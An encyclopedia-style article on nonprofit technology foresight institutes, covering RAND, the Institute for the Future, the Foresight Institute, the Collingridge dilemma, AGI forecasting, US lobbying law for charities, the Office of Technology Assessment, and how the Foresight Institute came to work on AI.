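# Nonprofit technology foresight institutes and their work on AI

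## What a technology foresight institute does

A technology foresight institute studies technologies while they are new, or before anyone can build them, and tries to influence how they develop. Its staff work out what a technology could do and what could go wrong, then take their findings to people who can influence it, such as legislators, funders and engineers. Many of these institutes are nonprofits. Over the past eighty years their subjects have included satellites, nuclear war and nanotechnology, and a growing part of their work now concerns artificial intelligence (AI).

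Foresight institutes differ from other people who think about technology because they try to influence events, so they have to produce findings while someone can still use them. A historian can stop at understanding a machine, and an investor may only want to know which firm will sell the most machines.

### Foresight, forecasting and technology assessment

The terms "foresight", "forecast" and "technology assessment" overlap in everyday use. Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to inform decisions that people face now. The OECD's *Strategic Foresight for Better Policies* (2019), a guide for senior officials, defines it in almost the same way, as "structured and explicit exploration of multiple futures". A forecast is a checkable statement of what will happen and by when, ideally with a probability. Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects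 on society, usually for a legislature or government.

A forecast about AI that automates software engineering can start from data collected by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures the length of the software tasks that an AI completes about half the time, counted in the working time a skilled person would need. According to *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a study by the British Government Office for Science, that length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which works out at a doubling roughly every three months. Someone who expected the pace to hold might write: "By the end of March 2027 an AI will complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person a full working month. Probability: 60 percent." The 60 percent is only an illustration, but the forecast has a date and a measure, so anyone can check in April 2027 whether it came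 true. The Government Office for Science warns that METR's figure covers one kind of task at partial reliability and does not imply the same autonomy elsewhere. A minister of education also could not work out from the forecast what to do.

A foresight team starts from the minister's problem and tests plans against several possible futures, without predicting which will arrive. The same British study describes five versions of 2030 and deliberately gives no likelihoods for them. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and job losses stay within certain sectors and roles. In "Augmented Growth", AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, but humans stay involved in most work and many new roles appear. In "Transformation Economy", AI has similar ability, but firms push humans out of most tasks and the profits go largely overseas. Suppose the minister plans to pay for the training of 50,000 programmers.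 The team would ask how that plan fares in each of the five futures. If it does well in Slow Burn but badly in Transformation Economy, a shorter course, or one that teaches something besides programming, might be a better choice.

An assessor would begin with the technology itself. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, does much of this work. Congress created a dedicated Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972 and defunded it in 1995, and GAO took up such studies in 2002. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) defines technology assessment as a balanced analysis of how an innovation interacts with society, the environment and the economy, including its indirect and delayed effects. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision,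 is a brief example. It explains how agents work, reports that the best one in a study finished about 30 percent of software development tasks unaided, and lists benefits as well as dangers such as misuse, undetected mistakes and lost jobs. It closes with questions for policymakers, including how to evaluate an agent before using it. The 30 percent figure went out of date within months, which is a persistent problem for assessments of fast-changing technology. In its full assessments, GAO may also include policy options, but it does not endorse any of them.

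The three overlap. The OECD describes forecasting as an attempt to predict a single correct version of the future, but a forecaster may put 60 percent on one outcome and 40 percent on the rest. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) includes prediction markets and trained forecasters among the tools of foresight. A rule of thumb from the Singapore government's Centre for Strategic Futures is probably more useful in practice: "Prediction works when patterns hold, but foresight helps when they break." Nobody knows beforehand which patterns will break, so most institutes do some of both.

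### From RAND to the Foresight Institute

This kind of work grew out of military planning. In 1946 the US Army Air Forces set up Project RAND under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, to keep the civilian scientists who had helped win the war. According to RAND's *Our History*, the first assignment was to design a "world-circling spaceship" in three weeks. The report, more than 200 pages of hand-drawn charts and equations, came out that May and explained how the United States could put a satellite into orbit. Sputnik launched eleven years later. The engineers had taken a machine that nobody could yet build, checked it against known physics, and reported to a client who could pay for the next step. Much of the foresight work since then has followed the same pattern.

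RAND left Douglas in 1948 and became an independent nonprofit. The Ford Foundation lent it $1 million interest-free and guaranteed a bank loan, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *RAND Corporation*. Through the Cold War, RAND's researchers studied nuclear deterrence, including how American bombers could survive a surprise attack. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a war with each other, so the researchers had no past cases to learn from, which may be why so many foresight methods come from RAND. Herman Kahn developed the scenario technique there, according to Cornish (2007) in *The Search for Foresight*. Olaf Helmer and colleagues developed the Delphi method, a way of questioning experts repeatedly and anonymously.

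In 1968 Helmer, the engineer Paul Baran and the forecaster Theodore Gordon were among the founders of the Institute for the Future (IFTF), a RAND spin-off that also began with Ford Foundation support. They wanted to apply RAND's tools to civilian questions. The institute's articles of incorporation refer to dealing with social and economic questions "before they become tomorrow's critical problems". Two years earlier, Helmer and others had written a prospectus that proposed exploring possible futures, establishing which were desirable and why, and then looking for ways to make those more probable. That last step takes an institute beyond study and into politics, because someone has to decide which futures are desirable.

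Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to focus on nanotechnology. It now supports research, including AI projects, through grants, prizes, events and fellowships.

### The Collingridge dilemma

All these organisations face a difficulty that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know the harm is coming and can still change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his best-known line, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

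In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, the philosopher Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's own example, the motor car. In 1908 a manufacturer could easily have altered the car's design, but nobody could have anticipated smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but by then many other technologies depended on the car, so changing it meant changing them too. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) discusses a related difficulty for lawmakers dealing with AI, the "pacing problem", in which legal institutions cannot keep up with technical change.

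*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of Collingridge's dilemma. Governments can keep their rules flexible and adjust them as they learn, or researchers can try to work out very early which futures a technology might lead to. Foresight institutes take the second approach, though Collingridge himself thought that prediction was bound to fail. In his view, people making early decisions about a technology can't list all the possible outcomes, let alone assign probabilities to them. He advised them to prefer decisions whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to undo.

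Croy identified a problem with this advice. Flexibility costs money, and how much a developer should spend on it depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be. In 1908 nobody could have put a price on monitoring the air for a kind of pollution that nobody expected. Collingridge's remedy therefore needs some of the prediction that he had ruled out. Croy answers that prediction comes in degrees. People in 1990 could foresee the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could foresee those of the petrol car. This seems right, and it gives an institute a modest job. Its staff need to know somewhat more than others do, somewhat earlier, and to point out where flexibility is worth the money.

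Experience since 1980 also counts against the bleakest reading of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews about forty years of managing environmental and safety risks in industrial democracies and finds considerable success. New technologies often do harm in ways regulators already understand, such as smoke from combustion. Even nuclear power, which Collingridge took as the clearest case of his dilemma, has a strong safety record outside Chernobyl, because engineers could build several layers of protection into a small number of closely watched plants. According to the article, control is harder where the mechanism of harm is new, where the danger depends on how people and governments react, and where the technology is a broad and poorly defined set of capabilities. AI arguably fits all three descriptions.

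### Existential risk, AGI and the trouble with definitions

Some institutes concentrate on existential risk, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002 for the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that could never end would count, even if billions of people lived under it. Foresight matters more for these risks because an existential catastrophe by definition can't be corrected, which makes it the kind of mistake Collingridge advised avoiding. Official documents have also raised the concern, and the Government Office for Science writes that AI could cause "potentially even existential" harms if governments do not intervene.

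Much of this worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or above. Other definitions are also in use. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight. One requires an AI that matches the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, another requires AI that can carry out nearly all of AI research itself, and a third requires economic or social change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The choice matters because an AI can meet one definition and not another. For example, an AI that completely automated software engineering might speed up AI research enormously but still be unable to do most economically valuable work, since it could not nurse a patient or lay a pipe.

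Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass humans depend on how that milestone is defined. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. For the "full automation of labor", the median was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the 69-year gap to the need for businesses to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them, and part to the wording of the questions. In early 2026, the central estimate for AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, was about 2033, under criteria that set a lower bar than many definitions do. A journalist could therefore cite a respectable source for AGI being either seven or ninety years away. Even specialists use these terms inconsistently. Sarma and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence in their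 summary as outperforming humans at every task, but in a later chapter as doing most jobs at least as well as a typical human, which is a much easier test.

A forecast date can also refer to different stages. An AI with some ability may exist inside one company well before it is widely used, and its effects on jobs or productivity may come later still. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Still, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on employment before 2045 may both turn out to be right. Safety rules have to be ready for the earlier date, because a dangerous ability can do harm before most people have access to it, while retraining schemes can wait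 for signs in the labour market. In 2024 exercises that RAND researchers wrote up, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

### The institutes and their tasks

Besides RAND, the Institute for the Future and the Foresight Institute, six organisations matter for the history of foresight on AI:

- The Future of Humanity Institute was a research centre at the University of Oxford, which Bostrom founded in 2005 and which closed in 2024.
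- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 under another name and studies how AI smarter than humans could escape human control.
- The Future of Life Institute, which dates from 2014, funds research and campaigns on large-scale risks, above all from AI.
- The Forecasting Research Institute runs forecasting tournaments and surveys experts on AI.
- Epoch AI collects data on the computing power, cost and abilities of AI models.
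- The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios and builds models of when advanced AI will arrive.

Technology foresight institutes do much the same work, in roughly the same order. The founders first choose a legal form, which largely determines who can fund them and who can overrule them. RAND, for example, needed a loan from a foundation before it could separate from an aircraft manufacturer. They then choose a subject that is developed enough to study but can still be influenced. They study it by asking experts, extending trends, analysing designs or writing scenarios. Then they act on the results, which may mean briefing officials, publishing, funding research or campaigning. Finally, they check what they got right. For AI, this checking has hardly begun. Sarma and colleagues report that the field lacks resolved forecasts, meaning forecasts whose outcomes are already known. Without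 them, nobody can test whether events that forecasters call 60 percent likely happen about 60 percent of the time.

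## Choosing between a nonprofit, a company and a government body

Someone who wants to study where AI is heading can found a nonprofit, work inside a company or persuade a government to set up an office for it. The same people could use the same methods in all three, but the choice affects who funds them, how much they may publish, how much they can learn about what AI developers keep private, and what happens to them if they reach a conclusion that someone powerful dislikes.

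| | Nonprofit | Company | Government body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors, foundations or clients | Customers or the parent firm | Taxpayers, usually through a yearly budget |
| Who chooses the question | Staff and donors, or the client | Managers or the customer | Legislators or ministers |
| What it may publish | Nearly anything, unless a contract forbids it | Whatever managers think will not hurt the business | Most findings, apart from official secrets |
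| Inside information | Little, unless a company or agency agrees to share | A great deal about itself, little about rivals | Other agencies' data, and company data mostly by agreement |
| After an unwelcome finding | A donor or client may leave | Managers can shelve the work | Politicians can cut the budget or close the office |

These tendencies have many exceptions. Two nonprofits can differ from each other more than either differs from a company, mainly because their funding comes from different sources.

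### Nonprofits with donors and nonprofits with clients

The Foresight Institute took in $9.36 million in 2024 and spent $3.75 million, according to ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*, which draws on the institute's tax filings. Donations made up about 86 percent of the income, and most of the rest came from fees and asset sales.

Gifts arrive unevenly. The institute took in $814,000 in 2013, more than four times its income of the year before, and then spent more than it earned in each of the next three years. Its income was $173,000 in 2015. In 2024 it was 54 times that amount, which left the institute with net assets worth more than two years of spending. Staff can study whatever they think important if a donor will fund it, but donors can stop giving without explanation.

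The Institute for the Future has a similar income, $8.9 million in 2024, but less than $20,000 of it came from gifts, according to ProPublica's *Institute For The Future*. "Program services", in practice work that clients pay for, brought in 99 percent of revenue. The institute lost $522,000 that year, and its net assets would have covered about two months of spending. Having to sell its work has probably also affected what it publishes. In the early 1970s Helmer wrote a "Future State of the Union" report, modelled on the president's yearly address. By the end of that decade the institute's main product was the Ten-Year Forecast, which it sold to clients.

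RAND also works mostly for clients, on a far larger scale. It took in $556 million in the year to September 2025, including $426 million from contracts and grants, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*. Federal agencies supplied 92 percent of its contract and grant revenue in the United States. RAND acknowledges that it chooses topics largely in response to requests from clients and grantmakers. Its researchers therefore have a reader who asked for the work, whereas the Foresight Institute has to find one. But an agency is unlikely to commission a study of a problem it hasn't noticed.

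For such problems RAND relies on gifts, which it uses for questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients. For example, RAND's own AI centre started a report on forecasting AGI and paid for it from gifts, grants and operating income. Sarma and colleagues state that donors and clients have no influence over the findings. RAND's gift income almost tripled in a year, from $33 million to $97 million. But donors restricted when or how RAND may use about three quarters of that money, so staff cannot always choose which questions the gifts fund.

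A university centre is also a nonprofit, but not an independent one. The university provides its reputation, students and administration, and academics expect to publish their findings. In return, the university controls appointments and often fundraising. The Future of Humanity Institute, for example, closed after the Oxford faculty that housed it froze its hiring.

### What US law allows a charity to do in politics

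The Foresight Institute, like many similar American institutes, is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Such charities pay no income tax on their charitable work, and donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In exchange, the charities accept limits on political activity, which matter to an organisation that exists to influence events.

The ban on election campaigning by charities is absolute. A charity that supports or opposes a candidate, even indirectly, can lose its tax exemption, according to *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* from the IRS, the federal tax authority. A charity may hold a public forum on AI policy or publish a voters' guide, provided it treats the candidates evenly.

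Charities may lobby in moderation. The IRS counts contacting legislators to support or oppose legislation as lobbying, along with urging the public to contact them. Legislation includes bills and referendums but not the decisions of courts or executive agencies, so an institute can press a regulator to change its rules without this counting toward its lobbying limit. Educational material on policy, such as a study of how AI might affect employment, doesn't count either. A letter asking senators to vote for a particular retraining bill would count.

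By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, which is a vague standard to plan by. Most charities can choose a numerical test instead. Under the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, the allowance starts at 20 percent of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its charitable purposes. The rate on further spending falls in steps to 5 percent, and the total is capped at $1 million. If all $3.75 million that the Foresight Institute spent in 2024 counted, its allowance would be $225,000 plus 5 percent of the $2.25 million above $1.5 million, or about $337,000. RAND would reach the $1 million cap, which is less than 0.2 percent of its spending. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and it may lose its tax exemption if it lobbies excessively over four years.

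An institute that wants to campaign extensively for new laws can set up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal* (2024), such an organisation may lobby without limit and may take part in election campaigns, as long as election work is not its primary activity. Donors generally can't deduct what they give to it.

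Charities above a modest size must also file public accounts, so a prospective funder can check an institute's income and its chief executive's pay before the first meeting. Charity Navigator, a site that rates charities, marks the Foresight Institute down on its page *The Foresight Institute* for not posting its tax form on its own website.

### Companies

The scenario group Shell has run since the early 1970s is probably the best-known foresight team in any company. It became famous because its planners, led by Pierre Wack, had described a sudden jump in the oil price before the Arab embargo of 1973 caused one. The group is part of the company's planning staff and writes first for the managers who decide where to drill and what to build. It does not have to raise money or look for an audience. Shell also publishes versions of its scenarios, including a 2025 set on AI and energy, with legal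 notices that they are not predictions or business plans.

The usual argument for doing foresight in a company is that mistakes cost it money. An oil company that misjudges demand may spend billions on a field it doesn't need. A nonprofit that makes the same mistake loses some reputation at most, and perhaps none if nobody goes back to check. For a similar reason, Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as useful evidence about AI, since investors are betting their own money on what they expect.

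However, a company has little reason to publish a finding that could hurt it. In 1988 Shell completed a confidential report on how carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could warm the climate. The study was competent, but the public could not read it until 2018, after the Dutch journalist Jelmer Mommers had obtained a copy.

Some firms sell forecasts to others. Gartner sells technology research by subscription, and Good Judgment Inc sells probability forecasts from people with measured records of accuracy. These firms have no oil or AI business to protect, which is an advantage. But they can't give away much of what they sell, and customers may have to wait years to learn whether a long-range forecast was accurate. Until then, a confident, alarming forecast may well sell better than a cautious one.

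AI developers forecast their own technology, sometimes in official documents. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Sarma and colleagues, leaders at the most advanced AI companies are among the credible forecasters who put AGI one to four years away.

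AI companies have information that outsiders lack. When OpenAI trained GPT-4, its engineers predicted one measure of the finished model's performance from small models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. An outsider could not have done this, because OpenAI kept the small models and their results to itself. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company also declined to disclose the model's size or how much computing power it had used, citing competition and safety. Sarma and colleagues consider AI that speeds up AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. They argue that the companies are best placed to measure it, and that outsiders' estimates would be much less reliable because they would have to rely on indirect signs.

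Sarma and colleagues nevertheless recommend that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. An AI company that forecasts rapid progress may find it easier to raise money. One that forecasts serious harm may invite regulation or gain a reputation for candour. A company also partly controls whether it meets its targets, because it can move staff and computing power towards them. Its forecasts may still be right, and they are some of the best evidence available, but an outsider can't easily tell how much of a published date comes from data and how much from the company's interests.

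### The US Office of Technology Assessment

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment because it relied on interested parties for information, much as legislators now rely on AI developers. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees relied on testimony from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the office's board consisted of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and a non-voting director. Committee chairs could request studies for themselves or for other members of their committees, and the board could also request them. The director could start a study after consulting the board.

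The office had better access to information than any nonprofit could expect. Executive agencies had to supply the data it asked for, and its board could issue subpoenas by majority vote. It could publish its findings unless national security or the board prevented it. Its reports laid out options and their consequences without recommending one. Over 23 years it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, and its budget grew from $2 million to $21 million.

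The choice of questions was disputed from early on. Russell Peterson, the second director, who left in 1979, wanted the office to warn Congress of problems that no committee had raised. According to the encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment*, he had the office draw up its own list of priorities, from technology in space to the effects of technology on employment. This was closer to the original idea of an early warning system, but Congress had also wanted an office that answered its committees.

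In 1984 the office published a background paper that cast doubt on whether the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, would work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the staff of putting the political aim of discrediting the project ahead of balanced analysis. Experts from the missile defence programme and from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, questioned the paper's technical accuracy. The director then asked three outside analysts to review it, and they advised against withdrawing it. Heritage replied that the three had already been unsympathetic to missile defence. Four years later Senator Jesse Helms was still calling the office's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". Representative Rush Holt, who later campaigned to revive the office, said that its staff had seen that the technology wouldn't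 work as claimed. A careful method doesn't protect an office from such accusations, because people who want a project to go ahead will look for bias in any report against it.

Both friends and critics of the office complained more often that it was slow. A study could take 18 months or longer, and some came out after Congress had already decided. The office tried to make up for this with briefings, testimony and working papers. Early critics had objected that it wrote too many short analyses, while later ones objected that it concentrated on long studies.

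Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and set out to shrink the government, including Congress's own staff. The Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the Office of Technology Assessment's duties. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, which dates from that debate, says the objections to the office closely resembled those raised before it existed. Representative Ron Packard, who led the effort in the House, called the staff "good, solid professionals" but said that other agencies did the same work. The office's staff disagreed, writing in *The OTA Legacy* that the General Accounting Office mainly evaluated existing programmes and the Congressional Research Service supplied quick information, while their own studies went deeper. A plan to keep a smaller version of the office inside the Congressional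 Research Service failed, and the office closed on 29 September 1995.

Later events suggest that the claim of duplication was mostly wrong. Packard and others had expected the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to fill part of the gap. Congress used them more at first, but soon returned to its earlier level. GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year. Many of the 750 documents were short, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but the difference is still very large. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2006 that outside bodies were a poor substitute because the National Academies tend to tell Congress what to do when members would rather see their options, and university research seldom arrives when Congress needs it.

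Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment. In 2019 the House voted to spend $6 million to restart the office, but the final budget left the money out. The Government Accountability Office now has a dedicated science and technology team and lists emerging technology among its five priorities for 2027. It also expects to have 10 percent fewer staff that year than at the end of 2024.

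### Parliamentary offices in Europe and the AI institutes

Several European parliaments have kept offices of this kind for decades. France has had one since 1983. Members of parliament sit on it and write its reports, so it is harder for their colleagues to dismiss the reports as the work of outsiders. The German Bundestag has had an office since 1990. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology runs it under contract, and a parliamentary committee picks the subjects. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, is best known for briefings of a few pages, short enough to read before a debate. These offices are much smaller than the American one was, which may have made them less tempting to cut. But Denmark's government stopped funding the Danish Board of Technology, which continued from 2012 as a nonprofit foundation.

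Governments have also created bodies specifically for AI, including the UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Sarma and colleagues name both among the organisations that evaluate what AI models can do. This work is narrower than foresight because staff mostly test existing models, but the results supply evidence for forecasts. Both began in 2023 as "AI safety institutes" and have relied largely on voluntary agreements to examine companies' models before release. They can also use classified knowledge about weapons and hacking, which a nonprofit usually can't.

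The main weakness of a government body is that the government can redirect it without finding any fault in its work. In 2025 the British and American governments both replaced the word "safety" in their institutes' names and revised the institutes' tasks. The British government announced that its institute would concentrate on security and not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Trump administration told the American centre to help industry as well as test for risks to national security.

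Governments also use foresight when they write national AI plans. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, looked for eight foresight methods in national strategies. They describe their sample as 15 to 20 strategies, and their table lists 20, including those of the United States, China, India and Brazil. They found expert panels in 80 percent of the strategies, horizon scanning (the systematic search for early signs of change) in 65 percent, scenarios in 55 percent and the Delphi method in 25 percent.

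These figures probably overstate how much foresight went into the strategies. Azin and Zandhessami counted methods that a document used implicitly as well as those it named, so a government that had only consulted some specialists might have counted as using an expert panel. They also chose the countries for variety, out of more than 60 with AI strategies, so the percentages don't describe governments in general. They give the period as 2017 to 2025, but no strategy in their table is later than 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Still, the order of the methods is believable, because a ministry can assemble a panel in a few weeks, whereas a Delphi study takes several rounds of questions and may reach a conclusion the minister doesn't want.

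### Matching the form to the task

A nonprofit funded by donors is well suited to issuing warnings that no client has asked for, preferably with several donors so that no single one can end the work by leaving. If legislators need the findings before a vote, the legislature's own research office is a better choice, provided that it can write quickly and both parties see it as theirs. A government should run the tests of whether an AI could help someone build a weapon, because its staff can compare the results with secret information and keep the dangerous details out of print. A company is the natural place to study its own investments. It may also be the only organization that can measure how much AI is speeding up its research, though someone outside the company should check the figures.

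Some tasks need a mixture of these forms. RAND is a private nonprofit that operates four research centres for the US government, and at the German parliamentary office, a university's researchers work on questions from politicians. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which began in 2005, was a partnership between the Pew Charitable Trusts, a foundation, and the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research centre that Congress had created. The project aimed to identify risks to health and the environment while companies were still developing nanotechnology, without arguing for or against the technology. Its advisers included an executive from the chemical company DuPont and a senior scientist from Hewlett-Packard. Its staff testified before Congress and kept a public inventory, compiled without inside information, of consumer products whose makers said they contained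 nanomaterials.

The project had a foundation's money, advisers from industry and a host that legislators knew. Such an arrangement also exposes an institute to its partners' troubles. In March 2025, long after the project had wound down, President Trump ordered the Wilson Center, its former host, to shrink to the minimum that the law requires.

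## How institutes came to work on AI

Among the older institutes now known for their work on AI, only the Machine Intelligence Research Institute started with AI, and its founders intended to build an AI themselves. The Foresight Institute started with nanotechnology. The Future of Humanity Institute spent much of its early effort on the ethics of human enhancement, and the Future of Life Institute started with an interest in several technologies. By the early 2020s, all four were doing substantial work on AI.

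The institutes may have taken up AI because they saw that it had become the most pressing subject, or because a small circle of people who read the same books and knew the same donors spread interest in it from one institute to the next. Both explanations could be true, but they predict different things about who took up AI and when.

### The Foresight Institute's roots in the space movement

The Foresight Institute grew out of an argument about whether humanity was running out of room. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study for the Club of Rome, projected that growing population and industry would reach the planet's limits within about a century. Times Higher Education's *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray* describes two ways to escape these limits that seemed possible at the time, leaving the planet or using radically new technology on it. The physicist Gerard O'Neill argued for leaving,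 and proposed orbiting colonies inside enormous rotating metal cylinders. In 1975 his supporters founded the L5 Society, named after a point in space where gravity would help keep a colony in place.

Eric Drexler belonged to this movement as a student, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Visioneers* (2013), before he turned to nanotechnology. He and O'Neill are the main characters of the historian Patrick McCray's book *The Visioneers* (2012). McCray uses the word for people who not only speculate about a technology but also work on designs, promote the idea and look after the community that forms around it. Drexler soon had an organisation, which a person needs to do all of this for decades.

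### AI in *Engines of Creation*

In 1981 Drexler published a technical paper on how engineers might learn to build with individual atoms. Living cells already contain molecular machines made of protein. Engineers could redesign proteins to make better machines, then use those to build even better ones. After several generations they would have machines that could build almost any molecular structure. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), written for general readers, Drexler called these machines assemblers. He expected them to make goods cheap, cure most diseases and open up space, but also to make new kinds of weapons and accidents possible.

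Drexler included AI in the book because someone who can build any arrangement of atoms still has to find out which arrangements are worth building, and human engineers might take a very long time to do that. According to the Foresight Institute's history of its own work, he discussed machine intelligence that would automate engineering design and scientific research. He left open whether such machines could be conscious. He also warned that people who study one trend by itself will probably go wrong, because progress in one technology speeds up others. A later chapter names thinking machines, along with assemblers that copy themselves, as a threat to life on Earth.

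In the book, Drexler also made an argument that people now make about AI. He thought that commercial and military competition would eventually produce the most powerful technologies, whatever any one country decided, and that a local ban would only drive the work underground or abroad. He therefore recommended preparing for the technology. Dangerous experiments could take place in sealed laboratories, for instance, and a large consortium could develop the core technology openly so that nobody suspected a secret weapons programme.

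The institute's history, which runs to 2017, puts both advanced nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence at the centre of its founding vision. Some of this is probably hindsight, because hardly anyone used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" before the 2000s. One exception was the physicist Mark Gubrud, who used it in a paper for the institute's 1997 conference. AI was certainly in the book from the start. But for its first thirty years the institute spent most of its effort on nanotechnology, and AI was a side interest of people who had come for other reasons.

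### Building a community around nanotechnology

Drexler, Christine Peterson and James Bennett founded the institute in the year the book came out. Many of the first members came from the L5 Society and wanted a smaller group focused on nanotechnology. According to Reason's *The Conquest of the Future*, the founders deliberately placed the institute near the money of Silicon Valley, and two software entrepreneurs, Mitch Kapor of Lotus and John Walker of Autodesk, were early supporters. Kapor also paid for two sister organisations in 1991. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing worked on the technology itself, and the other dealt with constitutional questions that new technology might raise.

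In October 1989 the institute's staff held a research conference in Palo Alto for scientists from fields that seemed to lead towards atomic precision, including protein design and molecular electronics. Many of these scientists had little reason to meet otherwise. A second conference followed in 1991, and a third in 1992 brought in investors, students and policymakers. From 1993 the institute gave a prize, named after the physicist Richard Feynman, for progress towards building with atoms. The chemist Fraser Stoddart won it in 2007, nine years before he shared a Nobel Prize for molecular machines.

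Members who promised five years of support became Senior Associates and attended small private gatherings. These covered more than nanotechnology, and the November 1995 agenda included computer security, which the organisers thought important for developing nanotechnology safely. In 2022, security became the institute's main approach to AI. Many of its donors and members worked in software, so it had people who could discuss AI and computer security long before it had a programme on either.

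### The blog post and the gathering of 2000

In May 2000 the institute started a blog, Nanodot, to report progress towards atomically precise manufacturing, but its first post announced a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", a long paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer of about twenty. Yudkowsky discussed how to build a general intelligence, and in particular a "seed AI", one that could understand and rewrite its own source code. Such a program might make itself a little better at programming, use that skill to make a larger improvement, and continue from there.

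That same month, Yudkowsky attended a gathering hosted by the Foresight Institute, where he talked with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel about setting up an organisation for this kind of AI. By July the three had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Foresight Institute had helped to start an AI institute, by hosting the gathering, about seventeen years before it held its first workshop on AGI policy.

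Its own staff stayed with nanotechnology. From 2000 to 2006 they worked with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing on guidelines for developing it responsibly. They also had to defend the idea, which the chemist Richard Smalley attacked in a published exchange with Drexler in 2003. A federal nanotechnology programme began in 2000, but most of its money went to new materials and tiny devices, and few of the researchers it funded were trying to build assemblers.

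In response, the institute first narrowed its subject, renaming itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute in May 2005. Staff had concluded that advocates of advanced nanotechnology lacked a clear path from existing laboratory work to the machines they described, and that without one few people would take the social questions seriously. They spent two years on a technical roadmap with Battelle, a research organisation. Several dozen people took part, three national laboratories hosted meetings, and the main document was 198 pages long. The institute took back its old name in 2009.

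### From a conference on AGI to workshops on policy

In January 2010 the institute held a conference on the "synergy" of molecular manufacturing and AGI. Its president, J. Storrs Hall, had been writing about the ethics of machines since 2000. Hall looked back over twenty years of conferences and admitted that nanotechnology was "shaping up differently from the neat visions" of 1989.

The institute's later programme doesn't suggest that disappointment with nanotechnology led it to move to AI at this point. Its 2013 and 2014 conferences were about atomic precision and combining molecular parts into larger systems, and its workshops in 2014 and 2015 dealt with energy and medicine. AI returned to the programme at a workshop in September 2016, in the role Drexler had given it thirty years earlier. The workshop's title included the phrase "digital control to physical matter", and the institute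 presented that year's Feynman Prizes there. Another workshop, on using AI to achieve atomic precision, followed in May 2017.

AI became a subject in its own right later in 2017, when the institute held a workshop on when AGI might arrive and what governments should do about it. Workshops followed in 2018 on how the great powers could coordinate over AGI, and in 2019 on cooperation more broadly. Staff scheduled the meetings just after the San Francisco area conferences of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many people worried about AI were already in town, which must have made it easier to fill a small workshop.

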